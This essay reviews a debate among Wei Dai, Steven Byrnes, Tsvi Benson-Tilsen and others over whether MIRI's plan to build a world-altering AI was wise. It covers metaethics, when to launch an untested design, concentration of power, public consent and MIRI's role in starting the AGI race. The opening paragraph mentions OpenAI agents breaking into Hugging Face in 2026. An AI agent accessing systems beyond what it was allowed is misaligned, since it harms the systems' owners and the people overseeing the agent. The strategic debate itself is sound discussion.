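Karnofsky and MIRI were each partly right. The language models of the early 2020s could answer questions about almost anything and did very little unless someone asked, which was closer to Karnofsky's picture than to MIRI's. But companies soon turned them into agents, because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes how to do it. In 2026, OpenAI agents went far beyond giving advice when they broke into Hugging Face. Tools gave the world some years with general but fairly passive AI, but they didn't remove the need to make agents safe.

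Karnofsky was wrong about one part of his third objection, where he gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. The leading AI companies now employ people to work on that problem. His prediction that MIRI's own theory would probably not matter has held up better, at least for the systems that companies have built so far. He later helped to lead Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest donor, so he evidently didn't regard his objections as final.

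### Five arguments that don't need alignment to be hard

Dai's essay of late 2025 gives five reasons why MIRI should not have planned to build a world-altering AI:

1. It was relying on its own untested moral philosophy.
2. A small team could not find all the safety problems in time.
3. Success would have given a few people enormous power.
4. Most of the world would not have agreed to it.
5. It encouraged others to join the race and made it harder to argue for a pause.

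Steven Byrnes offered to defend MIRI because nobody else had. He described his comment as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He thought the case for the plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, Dai couldn't show that the plan was a mistake by listing its faults without comparing it with the alternatives.

Byrnes believed that building a superintelligence would take good ideas rather than a great deal of computing power, and that people were already finding those ideas, so someone would build one sooner or later. He expected even a large international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, to have the first four faults. He granted that its procedures would be more ethical, but thought the result would probably be much worse than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010.

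This is a good reply to anyone who wants a different group to build the AI, but Dai wanted to slow AI down while people became smarter. Byrnes objected that delay would gain too little time, and that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI along with everything else. The first prediction now looks weaker because the most advanced AI has needed enormous numbers of chips, which governments can find. Better algorithms may change that.

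Oliver Habryka reread the old discussions and became more convinced that there had been a real debate, in which some people argued for going ahead and building the AI. He now thinks enhancement was a much better bet, but he credited Yudkowsky with saying throughout that the other side might be right.

Dai thought it was a bad plan to try to solve problems in metaethics on a deadline and then put the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers thought the answers were wrong. He thought metaethics called for the same caution as cryptography, where experts warn programmers not to invent their own ciphers because a cipher that looks unbreakable to its inventor often isn't.

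A commenter asked whether the approval of most philosophers would be worth much, since academic philosophy might reward the wrong things and someone outside it could reason correctly without convincing the profession. But the commenter also acknowledged that showing other people to be wrong doesn't show that you are right.

Yudkowsky had designed coherent extrapolated volition partly so that he would not have to write his own morals into an AI. That helps with particular moral questions, such as whether lying is ever acceptable, but MIRI would still have had to decide for itself whether an idealised version of what people want is the right goal, and which way of idealising people is correct. Dai conceded that the argument is weaker against the later plan for a limited AI, which would leave most moral questions to people, though even that AI would depend on a theory of how to make decisions.

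Byrnes replied that any project would have to make up its own metaethics. That may be true, but a project that isn't in a hurry can at least let other people look for the mistakes.

### Whether to launch

Dai's second argument contains a dilemma for a small team that has designed an AI and can find nothing wrong with it. The AI might still have safety problems that Dai calls "illegible", meaning that people can't easily see or understand them. A careful team would realise that it can't rule these out, so it would never launch, and the project would have been pointless. A team that launched anyway would be reckless.

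Some invented numbers show why finding no faults isn't very reassuring. Suppose that one in 20 of the designs a team might produce is really safe. Its checks pass every safe design, but they also pass a fifth of the unsafe ones. The probability that a design which passes is safe is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21

If outside reviewers find so many of the remaining flaws that only one unsafe design in 100 gets through, the probability becomes

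0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

The design hasn't changed. The difference comes entirely from how many people have tried to find something wrong with it.

Whether it is reckless to launch an AI that has a 21% chance of being safe depends on what will happen otherwise. Launching would roughly quadruple humanity's chances if the team gives the world a 5% chance of surviving without its AI, but it would be a terrible mistake if the team puts that chance at 50%. Byrnes's demand for a comparison therefore logically refutes the dilemma, because a careful team could sometimes be right to launch a design it seriously doubted.

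The team has to estimate how safe its own AI is and how dangerous everybody else is. Dai pointed out that people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless, and both errors would push the team towards launching. A small group working in secret has nobody outside to correct either estimate.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, disputed the other half of the dilemma. He thought a team could try to solve alignment without being overconfident, use the solution if it found one, and otherwise build nothing. He noted that much of MIRI had moved on to other things when alignment proved too difficult.

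A careful team's research has value even if the team never launches anything, because it may help somebody else or show that a method won't work. MIRI's behaviour is also some evidence that it could stop. Yudkowsky stopped planning to write code when he realised he didn't know how to make it safe, and MIRI dropped its main research when progress was too slow. But in both cases MIRI knew it had no solution, and Dai was worried about what it would do if it wrongly believed it had one.

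Benson-Tilsen said he would want someone to carry out the plan if they had a real solution, had checked everything three or four times, and had found a sane and moral way to govern the result. Dai didn't think a small team could check its work well enough, since even publicly reviewed proofs in cryptography sometimes fail. He thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short. He believed that if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

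Benson-Tilsen objected that this argument proves too much, because cryptographers do build systems that are probably quite secure. Amateurs are overconfident, but that doesn't mean experts can never know when they have succeeded.

Dai made the stronger argument in this exchange. Cryptographers can trust some of their systems because thousands of people have spent years trying to break them in public, and Dai said he would worry less about an AI design that had been through something similar. But Yudkowsky feared that publishing the details would teach careless people how to build AGI. MIRI's plan therefore needed public scrutiny to find flaws in the design and secrecy to keep it from careless people, and nobody in the discussion explained how it could have had both.

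### Power and permission

Benson-Tilsen took the concentration of power seriously but thought he would probably still tell the team to go ahead if the situation were desperate enough. Dai asked what the sane and moral way of governing the AI would have been, and whether anyone had written it down.

Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this objection in the original plan, because CEV was meant to take everyone into account. The later plan, for an AI that obeys its users, offered less of an answer, so the objection became stronger as MIRI's plan became more modest.

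MIRI also had no one's permission. Dai argued that most people would not have trusted it, or any similar group, if they had known what it was trying to do, and that going ahead would have broken widely held ethical rules. He compared this with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Dai was surprised that Benson-Tilsen, who had signed the statement, would still approve of such a plan. Benson-Tilsen explained that he thinks nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first.

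That position is consistent, but every company in the race can take it by saying that the others won't stop. To hold it honestly, a group needs good evidence that a halt is impossible, and should preferably have tried to get one. MIRI had arguments that a halt was impossible, but it didn't seriously ask governments for one until 2023.

MIRI didn't need a treaty in 2004, because nobody was close to building AGI. A campaign for one would almost certainly have failed anyway, since hardly anyone believed in the danger and there was no impressive AI to point to. MIRI could have studied alignment, argued openly that nobody should build AGI until people knew how to make it safe, and put off deciding whether to launch one. One participant in a related discussion guessed that more work on governance might have brought the recent public statements forward by a year or two.

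The research was therefore a reasonable bet, particularly when almost nobody else was working on the problem. The mistake was to combine it with a plan to build the AI and decide for everyone when it was ready. By 2013 MIRI had partly corrected this by changing its bylaws so that it would build an AI only "as necessary", but it didn't specify who would decide whether it was necessary.

### Did MIRI help to start the race?

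Two of the leading AI companies have links to Yudkowsky. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who invested in the company. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but couldn't find them.

The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from its chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a prominent critic, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but he was also in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

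Dai counts all this against MIRI's plan. Byrnes replied that Dai was mixing up trying to build a Friendly AI with telling the world how important superintelligence would be, and that MIRI could have done either without the other. He would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had started DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis never expected MIRI to build anything powerful. DeepMind also took a very different technical approach.

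The known links support Byrnes, since none of them involves anybody copying MIRI's designs or hurrying because MIRI was ahead. In the 2000 talk, Yudkowsky was promoting AGI rather than warning about it, because he still thought a superintelligence would be good by nature. Byrnes thought publicity about superintelligence had probably brought it closer, but the publicity also helped create the field of alignment, and he was unsure whether the overall effect was good or bad. By default he favours telling people when their lives are at risk. Dai can hardly object to the warnings in principle, since in 2004 he advised MIRI to put more of its resources into them.

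It is also hard to say how much difference Yudkowsky made. Computers were getting cheaper, and neural networks began to work very well in the early 2010s. Investors would probably have found AGI companies without an introduction from him, though perhaps a few years later. That delay might matter a great deal if alignment researchers needed the time.

Byrnes's distinction leaves out one way the plan itself could have encouraged rivals. MIRI warned that AGI was dangerous, but it also argued that somebody careful had to build it before somebody careless did. A person can accept that argument without expecting MIRI to succeed, and anyone who accepts it and considers themselves careful has a reason to start a company. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly in 2015, when they worried about leaving AGI to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, though they could have thought of this on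 their own. Spreading the argument is still a bad idea, because it leads people who distrust one another to race even if they all fear the result. Andrew Critch complained in 2022, as one reader recalled, that even two copies of MIRI would not cooperate with each other.

Dai's last charge was that MIRI's plan had made it very difficult for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money. A commenter found this plausible and asked for examples, but nobody gave any. For many years, people who worried about AI did largely dismiss the idea of slowing it down. But many of them, like Yudkowsky, thought governments would never agree to it, and they could have thought so even if MIRI had never planned to build AGI.
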